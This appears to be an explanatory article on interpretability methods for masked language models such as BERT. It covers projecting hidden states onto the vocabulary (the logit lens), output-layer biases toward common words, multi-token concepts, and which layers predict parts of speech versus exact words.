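# Reading Masked Language Models by Projecting Their Hidden States onto the Vocabulary

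## What does a masked language model do, and what is it about to say?

A masked language model is a neural network that fills gaps in text. Given the sentence "The capital of Alabama is [MASK].", where [MASK] marks the gap, it returns a probability for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, and a good model ranks Montgomery near the top. The best known is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues took the idea for *BERT* (2018) from the cloze test, a 1950s readability measure in which people restore words deleted from a passage.

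A language model passes a sentence through many layers of computation before it produces an answer. These layers produce vectors, long lists of numbers that a human reader can't interpret directly. The network's output layer turns a final vector into a score for every word, but a researcher can also give it a vector from the middle of the network. The result is a ranked list of words, called a readout. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the main techniques of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes inside. The review explains the technique for left-to-right models, the kind behind most chatbots, which write one word after another. For these models, the list is naturally a set of candidates for the next word. A masked language model doesn't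 predict a next word, so the same list needs a different interpretation.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and the BERT model in *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) has exactly 30,522. Common words are single tokens, while "flightless" is split into "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that a piece continues the one before. Each [MASK] stands for exactly one token, so *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which tested BERT on facts posed as sentences with a gap, had to leave out every fact whose answer takes two or more tokens. Montgomery is a single token, so BERT can give it as an answer.

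The Alabama sentence has nine tokens: five words, the [MASK], the full stop, and two special tokens that BERT adds, a classification token at the front and a separator at the end. The [MASK] occupies a masked position. The other eight positions are visible, meaning that the model receives the real token there.

Each token starts out as a vector, the sum of learned vectors for the token itself, its position in the sequence and the segment of text it belongs to. This vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two published BERT models and 1,024 in the larger. At the masked position, it initially encodes little more than the fact that the seventh token is masked, and nothing about capitals or Alabama.

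That information has to arrive through the layers, of which the smaller model has 12 and the larger 24. Each layer has two parts. Attention computes a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

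where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of attention and $f_i^{l}$ that of the feed-forward network. The vector $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of that position at that layer. For the Alabama sentence the smaller BERT computes 108 of them, nine positions through twelve layers.

So a hidden state is a running sum to which each layer contributes. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how such networks work, describes each part of a layer as reading from the stream and writing back by addition. This description fits BERT only approximately, because BERT also rescales the vector after every addition, a step the formula leaves out. Still, the running sum gives us a reason to try reading predictions from the middle of the network. A hidden state from layer 6 has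 the same number of dimensions as one from layer 12 and is an earlier stage of the same sum, so the output layer can be applied to it, though the result may not be meaningful.

Attention in BERT is bidirectional, so every position can draw on every other. Devlin and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's first GPT model, where a position can draw only on what is to its left. The difference hardly matters for "The capital of Alabama is [MASK]." because all the useful words come before the mask. In "The capital of [MASK] is Montgomery." the decisive word, "Montgomery", comes after the mask, and only a bidirectional model can use it at the masked position.

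### Training by masking

Language models are usually trained to predict each word from the words before it. This doesn't work with two-way attention, where each position can draw on all the others. Information about a word can travel to its neighbours and back, so after a few layers the network can predict the word by copying it. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding the words the network has to predict.

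Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a training passage at random. Of the picked tokens, 80% become [MASK], 10% become some other random token and 10% stay as they are. Their own illustration is the sentence "my dog is hairy" with "hairy" as the pick. Mostly the network receives "my dog is [MASK]", now and then "my dog is apple", and now and then the sentence unaltered. In all three cases it has to give back "hairy". The score is the cross-entropy loss,

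$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in C} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $C$ is the set of picked positions, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text and $p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the network gives to the original token. Confident correct answers cost almost nothing and confident wrong ones cost a lot. Training adjusts the weights to bring the sum down, over a million steps on books and English Wikipedia. On text held out from training, the 12-layer model reached a perplexity of 3.99 and the 24-layer model 3.23. A perplexity of four means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

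BERT's training includes the 10% shares of random and unchanged tokens because [MASK] never occurs in the tasks people later use BERT for, and a network that made predictions only at [MASK] tokens would be badly prepared for ordinary text. Of all tokens, about 12% are replaced by [MASK], 1.5% are replaced by random tokens, and another 1.5% are scored but left unchanged. This matters for readouts because the output layer also gets some training at visible positions. The network can't be certain which visible tokens will be scored or which have been replaced, so, as Devlin and colleagues argue, it has to keep a representation of every token that takes the context into account. When a visible token is scored, it is the right answer only half the time.

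The loss does not depend on what the output layer would predict at any other position. The hidden state at "Alabama" usually helps indirectly, by supplying information that the masked position can use through attention.

### From the gap to a list of probabilities

*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) uses the Alabama sentence to illustrate how to follow an answer through BERT. At the input, the masked position holds only the gap marker and its place in the sentence. In each layer, attention can add information from "capital", "Alabama" and the other words, whose positions also take in context from one another. After the last layer, the output layer compares the hidden state at the gap with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives about 30,000 raw scores, or logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model's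 answer is the full list of these probabilities, including the one for "Montgomery".

This list often has no clear winner. A documentation page for one version of the model, Hugging Face's *bert base cased*, shows that its top two words for "The man worked as a [MASK]." are "lawyer" at 4.8% and "waiter" at 3.7%. More than nine tenths of the probability is spread over other entries. This is reasonable, since the sentence doesn't determine the man's job and people would not agree on one either. *What BERT is not* (2019) compares BERT's probabilities for sentences such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had [MASK]." with the share of people who give each word. When the final list is this flat, the top token of a readout is a poor summary of the list, and a change of top token between two layers may mean very little.

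### What "about to say" means

BERT takes in a text with a gap and fills the gap in a single pass, so what it is "about to say" can only refer to depth in the network. A readout at the masked position after layer 6 is a guess at the filling with half the layers still to run, and the natural comparison is with the filling the model gives after layer 12. *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (Wang, 2019) presents a procedure for sampling whole sentences from BERT. The sentences were fluent, and they were more varied but slightly worse in quality than those of a left-to-right model. This procedure requires running BERT repeatedly, however, and few people use it that way.

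In a left-to-right model, the output at every position is a prediction of the following token. Such a model assigns a text of $L$ tokens the probability

$$P(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

where $x_{<k}$ stands for the tokens to the left of $x_k$, the only ones on which its probability depends. To find out what it would put after "The capital of Alabama is", one looks at the vector for "is". With BERT one looks at the gap itself. Petroni and colleagues had to observe exactly this difference when they compared the two kinds of model on the same facts, taking the vector just before the missing token in one case and the vector at the missing token in the other. The shift by one position sounds like bookkeeping, but it changes what a list of words means at every visible position. At "Alabama", a left-to-right model is trained to predict "is". BERT, on the rare occasions when training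 scores that position at all, is trained to predict whatever token originally stood there. Anyone who carries over the habit of reading a list as "candidates for the next word" will misread BERT.

The phrase "about to say" is literal again for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masks. In outline, such a model starts with the user's question followed by a row of masks where the answer will go. In each denoising step, it predicts a token for every masked position at once, keeps some of the predictions as text and leaves the other positions masked for later steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters and attention in both directions. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) describes the general type as a two-way transformer trained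 like a masked language model, so the account of masked positions in BERT largely carries over.

The training differs in one respect that turns out to be important. Where BERT has its fixed 15%, LLaDA draws a masking ratio $t$ at random between 0 and 1 for each passage and masks every token with that probability. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

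where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ the masked version and M the mask. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ restricts the sum to masked positions, and the factor $1/t$ compensates for the fact that a lightly masked passage has fewer of them. Because $t$ can be close to 1, the model gets practice on passages where almost everything is missing, which is the situation at the start of an answer. BERT never does. The loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so lowering it trains a model of whole texts and not only of isolated gaps.

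Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, they report that it averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024. After training to follow instructions, iLLaDA scored 67.1 on a slightly different set of benchmarks, against 77.1 for Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute the gap largely to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. iLLaDA has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 155,136 tokens, so a readout from it ranks about five times as many candidates as one from BERT.

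A readout from such a model can be ahead of the text in two ways. Within one denoising step, a middle layer may already favour the token that the last layer will predict. Across steps, the last layer may predict a token at a position that stays masked for some time. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Alabama?" and "Montgomery" ranks first in the readout at the fifth mask of the answer. The model may write "Montgomery" there three steps later, or it may write something else, because every step recomputes the predictions with more of the text filled in.

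### Two things to want from a readout

One can use a readout to predict what the model will output, then check the prediction by letting the model finish and counting how often the readout's top token matches the model's final token. One can also use a readout to interpret what information the vector contains. Rai and colleagues give the example of a list headed by "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", which suggests that the vector encodes something to do with breakfast. None of those words need appear in the output, and there is no final token to check the interpretation against.

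What a masked language model is doing can differ from what it is about to output, because a hidden state does more than help produce the token at its own position. He and colleagues tested this in diffusion models by training a variant in which masked positions could not attend to one another. Each position could still use the visible tokens and make its own prediction. The share of correct solutions fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku, and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, which require an arrangement that satisfies a set of clues. So in the ordinary model, hidden states at masked positions also help determine tokens elsewhere. Some of the information they carry may well be a draft of their own token, but training doesn't require all of it to be, or require the rest to resemble any word in the vocabulary.

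A readout can therefore be informative about the vector even if it fails to predict the model's output, and a readout that predicts the output perfectly may leave out most of what the vector holds. Neither kind of success shows that later layers use the words on the list. Rai and colleagues warn that explanations from vocabulary projection are correlational. Showing that the model relies on what the list suggests requires changing the vector and checking whether the output changes.

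## How is a hidden state turned into a ranked list of words?

BERT's output layer normally receives the hidden state from the last layer. To read out layer 6, a researcher gives the output layer that layer's hidden state instead and changes nothing else.

### BERT's output layer

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write the output layer in two lines. With $x$ for the hidden state,

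$$x' = \mathrm{GELU}(x\,W_{\mathrm{FC}} + b_{\mathrm{FC}})$$

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(x')\,W_{\mathrm{emb}} + b_{\mathrm{last}})$$

The first line describes a fully connected layer. In the smaller BERT, this layer multiplies the 768 numbers of the hidden state by a learned matrix $W_{\mathrm{FC}}$ and adds a learned bias $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$, so each number in the result is a weighted mixture of all 768. The GELU function then acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative numbers close to zero.

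The second line starts with layer normalisation,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x') = \frac{x' - m(x')}{s(x')} \odot \gamma + b_{\mathrm{LN}}$$

where $m(x')$ and $s(x')$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own 768 numbers. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts every vector on the same scale, however long or short it was before. The learned factors in $\gamma$ then stretch or shrink each number ($\odot$ means multiplication number by number), and another learned bias, $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$, shifts the result.

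The rest is a comparison with the vocabulary. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token, its embedding, and BERT uses these same embeddings at the input. The output layer takes the dot product of the normalised vector with each embedding, which is larger the more the two point in the same direction. It then adds the token's own bias from $b_{\mathrm{last}}$. The sum is the token's logit $z_i$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

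$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A higher logit always gives a higher probability, so softmax never changes the ranking.

GPT-2, a left-to-right model, has a simpler output layer. In the same notation it is $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W_{\mathrm{emb}})$, with no fully connected layer, no GELU and no separate bias for each token. After normalisation, GPT-2's last hidden state therefore has to match the embedding of a suitable next token directly, whereas BERT's doesn't have to, because $W_{\mathrm{FC}}$ can still change its direction.

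### A worked example

Suppose a model has vectors of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. After the fully connected layer, GELU and normalisation, the vector at the gap is (1, 0.5). The embedding of "Paris" is (2, 0), so its logit is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

| Token | Embedding | Logit | Probability | Logit with a bias of 1.5 on "the" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.31 |
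| London | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| the | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.19 | 2.5 | 0.51 |

"Paris" ranks first without a bias, but a bias of 1.5 on "the" moves "the" to the top, even though the vector is the same. Someone who saw only the list with the bias might conclude that the vector encodes an article, when it points mostly towards "Paris".

A bias inside the normalisation step is less precise. Adding (0, 0.75) to the vector gives (1, 1.25), with logits of 2 for "Paris", 2.25 for "London" and 2.5 for "the". Again "the" comes first, but "London" now ranks above "Paris" because its embedding also has a positive second number. Unlike $b_{\mathrm{last}}$, which can adjust each token's logit separately, $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ can raise a token only together with all the others whose embeddings point the same way.

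The vector's length also affects the probabilities. With no bias, doubling the vector to (2, 1) doubles the logits to 4, 3 and 2. The order stays the same, but the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.51 to 0.67.

### Applying it to an earlier layer

Projecting a hidden state from an earlier layer requires deciding how much of the output layer to use. Many papers on left-to-right models use only the matrix that produces the logits, usually called the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines vocabulary projection as $\mathrm{softmax}(z W_U)$, where $z$ can be any internal vector.

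Multiplying a hidden state by the embedding matrix alone skips only the normalisation in GPT-2. In BERT it also skips the fully connected layer, which is more serious because BERT is trained so that the last hidden state matches the right embedding after that layer has transformed it. The dot product then compares an untransformed hidden state with BERT's input embeddings. This comparison may be informative, but it doesn't show what BERT would predict if it stopped at this layer. A readout can be tested by applying it to the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's own probabilities. The full output layer does this by construction, but the embedding matrix alone generally doesn't.

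BERT and GPT-2 apply normalisation at different points. BERT normalises the running sum after every addition, so a hidden state leaves each layer already rescaled, and the output layer normalises again after its fully connected step. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the vector before each part of a layer. The running sum stays unnormalised until the output layer, so a faithful readout has to include that last normalisation.

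Many newer models replace layer normalisation with a simpler version that subtracts no mean and adds no bias. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write it for recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the numbers in $z$ and $\Gamma$ holds a learned factor for each of them.

Papers differ on whether to normalise. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) normalises intermediate hidden states before applying the output matrix, while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) applies the matrix directly. Skipping the division by $r(z)$ doesn't change the ranking because, as Gong and colleagues note, the division scales every token's logit by the same factor. But it does change the probabilities, as doubling the vector did in the example, and skipping the learned factors in $\Gamma$ can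 change the ranking. The Aya-23 study ignores matches below a threshold of 0.1, so its counts may depend partly on the length of its vectors.

For BERT, with the full output layer, the whole procedure is short:

1. Run the model once on the text and save the hidden state at every position after every layer.
2. Choose a layer $l$ and a position $i$, and take the hidden state $h_i^l$.
3. Apply the fully connected layer, GELU and layer normalisation with the weights the model already has.
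4. Take the dot product with every token's embedding and add that token's bias.
5. Sort the tokens by logit and keep the top of the list, with softmax probabilities if needed.
6. Check that the list for the last layer agrees with the model's own output.

TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, has a component for step 3 called *transformer_lens.components.bert_mlm_head*. It takes in a hidden state and, according to its declared types, returns a vector of the same width, so the user still has to compute the logits. Step 3 is more complicated for some diffusion language models because their output layer also needs the noise level, which measures how much of the text is still masked.

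Researchers must judge how much of the list to keep. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) projected vectors from models that reason without writing text and kept the top ten tokens. In three of their four models for arithmetic problems, those ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. In the fourth, it took the top 5,000 to reach the same share.

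### Where the method comes from

Kao, Wu and colleagues apparently were the first to apply this procedure to BERT, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (January 2020). Researchers usually studied what a hidden state contains by training a separate classifier on it, called a probe. The result then depends partly on the choice of classifier, and it is hard to distinguish what the model contributed from what the classifier learned by itself. BERT's existing output layer needed no further training. Kao and colleagues used ordinary sentences without masks, as most applications of BERT do, and could recover most of the input words from most layers.

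Later in 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist described the same idea for GPT-2 in the post *interpreting GPT*, saying they had not seen it elsewhere. The post calls it the logit lens, a name researchers now use for any direct application of a model's output layer to earlier layers. Kao and colleagues had looked for the input in the hidden states, whereas nostalgebraist looked for the model's predictions. The main example is a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. From early to late layers, the lists often started as nonsense, turned into words of the right part of speech and ended as good guesses. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", a middle layer's top prediction was "million" and the last layer's was a comma.

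The lists need not make sense in the middle of a network. The post points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same answers and still produce gibberish under the lens. It suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so leaving most of it unchanged is easy to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both arguments apply only partly to BERT, because it normalises the vector after each addition.

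Zhang and colleagues call this requirement basis alignment and warn that it may hold less well for the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward networks than for the running sum. Where it fails, a learned translator can convert the hidden state before it enters the output layer.

### What the output layer adds by itself

The biases can put words on a list that the hidden state did not supply. If $\hat{x}$ is the vector after the subtraction and division in layer normalisation, and $w_i$ the embedding of token $i$, the logit splits into three parts:

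$$z_i = w_i \cdot (\hat{x} \odot \gamma) + w_i \cdot b_{\mathrm{LN}} + b_{\mathrm{last},i}$$

Only the first part depends on the text. The other two come from the output layer and add the same list of scores to every BERT readout, whatever the sentence, position or layer.

To find out what is on that fixed list, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 5,000 passages with some tokens masked, averaged its predictions, and compared the average with how often each word occurs in BERT's training text. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. For BERT-base, the 12-layer model, the divergence was 0.20. Removing $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ raised it to 0.39, because rare words gained probability and common words lost it. Removing $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$ or $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ had little effect, giving 0.22 and 0.23 respectively.

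$b_{\mathrm{last}}$ matters surprisingly little, given that it has one number for each token and could store word frequencies directly. $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ has only 768 numbers and has to act through the embeddings, but it can still favor common words because their embeddings share a direction. In GPT-2's smallest version, the dot product of $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ with a word's embedding rises with the word's frequency (a rank correlation of 0.78). Removing $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ from this model raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83, but in the two largest versions it rose only to 0.17. In BERT, the effect does not shrink with size, and the divergence in the 24-layer model rose from 0.21 to 0.39.

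Kobayashi and colleagues also checked whether the vectors already contained the frequency information before $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ was added. In BERT-base, the mean absolute cosine between those vectors and the bias was 0.08, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.03, so the vectors may overlap slightly with the bias but are nearly orthogonal to it. Most of the preference for common words seems to enter in the output layer.

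If "the", "of" and a comma top the list read from layer 3, the output layer may have put them there. Early layers are especially prone to this. Normalisation brings every vector to the same scale, but if the vector doesn't point clearly towards any word's embedding, the first part of the logit differs little between tokens and the fixed parts determine the order. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this only at the last layer, so the size of the effect in earlier layers is unknown. Further training can also change the fixed list. After they trained the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between the bias and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

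#### Common words in newer models

Llama, Qwen and Gemma have no bias in their final normalisation, so they can't store word frequency there. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found it in the unembedding matrix. They looked for a single vector $d$ whose readout reproduces the frequencies of words in a large body of text, and found one in each of the model families they studied. The last vector before the logits then splits into $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, and the probability of a word $w$ becomes approximately

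$$p(w) \propto p_{\mathrm{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L(w)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{freq}}$ is the word's general frequency and $L$ comes from the remainder. With $\lambda = 1$ frequency counts in full, with $\lambda = 0$ it drops out, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses common words.

$\lambda$ changes with the text, unlike BERT's biases. It is low after "In the Louvre, we can find the" and higher after "In this world, we can find the". It falls as a coherent article goes on and jumps when the text suddenly switches to another article. Common words at the top of a readout from such a model can therefore be informative, because they may mean that the text gives the model little information for its prediction.

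They can also hide a better candidate. In one arithmetic problem about sharing cookies at a party, a small Llama model gave the word "invited" a probability of 16%, behind a comma and "and". It wrote the comma and left the host out of its count. When Liu and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to 65% of its value, "invited" came first and the answer was right. Over 1,536 such problems, this setting removed 14.3% of the model's errors. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two improved significantly, and picking the best setting for each model overstates the gain. The experiments cover only the last vector of left-to-right models.

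The bias towards common words doesn't always show up in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the plain logit lens gave common tokens far less probability in early layers than the model gave them in its final output. The fixed part used to correct a readout therefore has to come from the model and layer under study, not from a general rule.

#### A control

One way to measure the bias is to project a vector that carries no information about any particular text. In the worked example, an empty vector (0, 0) gives logits of 0 for the first two words and 1.5 for "the". Subtracting these from the biased logits of 2, 1.5 and 2.5 leaves 2, 1.5 and 1, so "Paris" ranks first again.

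In BERT, an empty (all-zero) hidden state is a cruder control. The bias $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$ still passes through GELU, and normalisation then scales the result up to full size, so the list may reflect a vector that never occurs in practice. The average hidden state of the same layer over many unrelated texts is more realistic, and it should come from masked positions if the readout comes from one. Because GELU and normalisation aren't linear, projecting this average gives different logits from projecting each hidden state and then averaging the logits. Each token's average logit is the more direct baseline, and a token stands out if its logit in the readout is well above that average.

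Several recent methods subtract some form of average. Gong and colleagues remove a background average from hidden states before comparing them. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a more selective filter. It splits the unembedding matrix into independent directions (its singular vectors), removes one at a time from the vector, and adds up the changes in the logits of the most frequent tokens. The directions with the largest and smallest singular values affected common tokens most.

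A corrected list no longer shows what the model would output. Sometimes the correct word for the mask is "the", and the subtraction may push it down the list. The uncorrected list is the right one for predicting the model's answer, while the corrected list is better for finding what distinguishes one hidden state from others in its layer.

### One token at a time

The output layer scores single tokens, so a name or phrase that takes two or more can't appear whole in a readout. This excludes a lot of ordinary vocabulary. *BEAR* (2024), a test of factual knowledge in language models, reports that 32% of country names take more than one token in the case-sensitive version of BERT and 27% in the case-insensitive version. RoBERTa, a closely related model that divides words differently, splits 88%. A readout can show at most fragments of such names, and a fragment may belong to many words.

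Earlier remedies changed the model. *Simple and Effective Multi-Token Completion from Masked Language Models* (Kalinsky, Kushilevitz and colleagues, 2023) adapted masked models to fill one gap with several tokens. *Expanding the Vocabulary of BERT for Knowledge Base Construction* (2023) gives multi-token names their own vocabulary entries and trains BERT further on filling masks. Both are useful for getting longer answers but less suited to inspecting the original BERT, since further training may change the hidden states.

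Work from 2026 tries to leave the model alone. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with the Jacobian lens, a translator based on the average effect of a layer's hidden state on the final layer. Their lists showed "black" where the text was about blackmail and "phot" where the unspoken idea was photosynthesis. To get whole words, they built what they call a template lens:

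- For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that break off just before the word would come.
- The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages.
- They subtracted the average over other words and corrected for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway.

The template lens produces one vector for the whole word, and the dot product of a hidden state with that vector scores the word much as an embedding would. On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the template lens did about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on words with more tokens. But the template lens takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, someone has to choose the words in advance, and a few words came up on many unrelated texts until the researchers filtered them out. The template lens also predicts the model's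 output less reliably. When the model's next word was on the list of 12,700 words, the lens ranked it in the top ten at the last layer only 67% of the time.

The same researchers also trained two models to describe a hidden state in free phrases. On the blackmail text, this "oracle lens" produced "blackmail him by revealing". The lens accounted for 31% of the variation in the hidden states, so the phrases leave out most of what the states contain.

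Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens starts from fragments in an ordinary readout and has the model complete them, so it needs neither a fixed list nor extra models. In one example, about a boundary around something with enough gravity to trap light, "black" was eighth on the list and "black hole" became a candidate. Averaging the vectors of the two tokens would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector, so the method puts each candidate into a fixed prompt, adds an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and takes the hidden states from the unrelated sentence. It then subtracts the background, which should leave a vector that reflects the candidate as a whole, and compares the result with the original hidden state.

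To test the method, Gong and colleagues split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and looked for the original among 500 words. The method found it in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 67% when using the first fragment or an average of both. On 2,400 sentences that hint at an unnamed concept, the method ranked the concept in the top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on which lens the fragments came from, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, success rose to between 80% and 99%. The main difficulty is therefore thinking of the right concept, as it is for someone who sees a fragment like "black" in an ordinary readout.

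Neither group tested a masked language model. The template lens looks easier to adapt than Concept Lens, since one could average BERT's hidden states at a [MASK] in suitable passages. Concept Lens relies on a model that can continue a phrase from its first token, and BERT does this poorly.

Longer entries don't help with ideas that have no settled name, or with relations between ideas. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. An idea can also be missing from the top of the list even when it has a single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate detector for past tense, and a past-tense sentence raised its signal by about six standard deviations. The word "past" stayed far down the list, even though the model used the tense correctly.

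## What does each layer predict at a masked position?

In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) tested BERT-base on STREUSLE, a corpus of English web reviews with 3,813 sentences and 55,590 tokens. They masked each token in turn and left the rest of its sentence visible. At each masked position, they applied BERT's unchanged output layer to the embedding that enters the first layer and to the hidden state after each of the 12 layers. This gave 13 predictions per token, or 722,670 in total.

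Aoyama and Schneider looked only at the top word of each readout, checking whether it was the original word and, if not, whether it had the same part of speech. To find the part of speech, they put the predicted word into the sentence and had an automatic tagger assign it to one of 17 categories, such as noun, determiner or pronoun. For example, if the reviewer wrote "garage" and a layer predicts "kitchen", only the part of speech matches.

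They wanted to check a popular view of BERT, that its lower layers handle grammar and its higher layers handle meaning. This view came from probes, which are trained classifiers. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) recount in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* that other researchers heavily contested it because a probe may learn the grammar by itself, an objection that doesn't apply to readouts.

The correct part of speech did emerge before the exact word. Part-of-speech accuracy rose steeply in the lower layers and levelled off towards the middle, while exact-word accuracy rose roughly steadily up to the top layer. The share of masked positions where a layer predicted the right part of speech but the wrong word peaked around layers 5 and 6, then fell as the exact word increasingly replaced other words with the same part of speech.

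The scoring favours this order to some extent. A correct word almost always has the correct part of speech, and there are only 17 parts of speech but about 30,000 tokens, so a rough idea of the sentence is often enough to predict the part of speech but rarely enough to predict the word. How far apart the two correct predictions appear, and for which words, is more informative than their order.

### The expected layer

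Aoyama and Schneider measured this with the expected layer, which Tenney and colleagues had introduced for trained classifiers in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). It is an average of the layer numbers in which each layer counts in proportion to the accuracy it adds:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,(S_l - S_{l-1})}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} (S_l - S_{l-1})}$$

Here $S_l$ is the accuracy of the readout after layer $l$, $S_0$ the accuracy at the embedding, and $L$ the number of layers. Take an invented model with four layers:

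| | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech correct | 10% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 1.67 |
| Exact word correct | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 3.00 |

For the part of speech, the four layers add 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, 60 in all. The expected layer is (1 × 30 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 10 + 4 × 0) / 60, or 1.67. For the exact word, most of the gain comes in the later layers, and the expected layer is 3. Equal gains at every layer would give an expected layer of 2.5 in this model and 6.5 in one with 12 layers.

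In BERT-base the expected layer was 3.68 for the part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. Both are below 6.5, so even for the exact word the lower half of the network contributed somewhat more than the upper half.

The formula can also be rearranged:

$$E = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \frac{S_L - S_l}{S_L - S_0}$$

Each term is the share of the total gain still missing after layer $l$. In the example, these shares are 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0 for the part of speech, which again add up to 1.67. This form makes it easier to see that the expected layer doesn't depend on how good the final predictions are. Words that BERT restores 20% of the time can have the same expected layer as words it restores 90% of the time.

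### Determiners early, names late

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of words. The table lists Aoyama and Schneider's expected layers for ten of their fourteen word classes. The last two columns cover only words inside multiword expressions.

| Word class | Part of speech | Exact word | Part of speech, multiword | Exact word, multiword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 1.80 | 2.08 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
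| Determiners | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.54 | 3.43 |
| Prepositions | 3.16 | 5.01 | 3.52 | 5.18 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 5.48 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 4.74 |
| Adjectives | 4.04 | 6.45 | 4.24 | 6.35 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 | 3.68 | 6.38 |
| Numerals | 5.70 | 6.73 | 6.81 | 7.23 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 | 4.61 | 5.96 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 | 4.48 | 6.99 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 | 6.11 | 7.88 |

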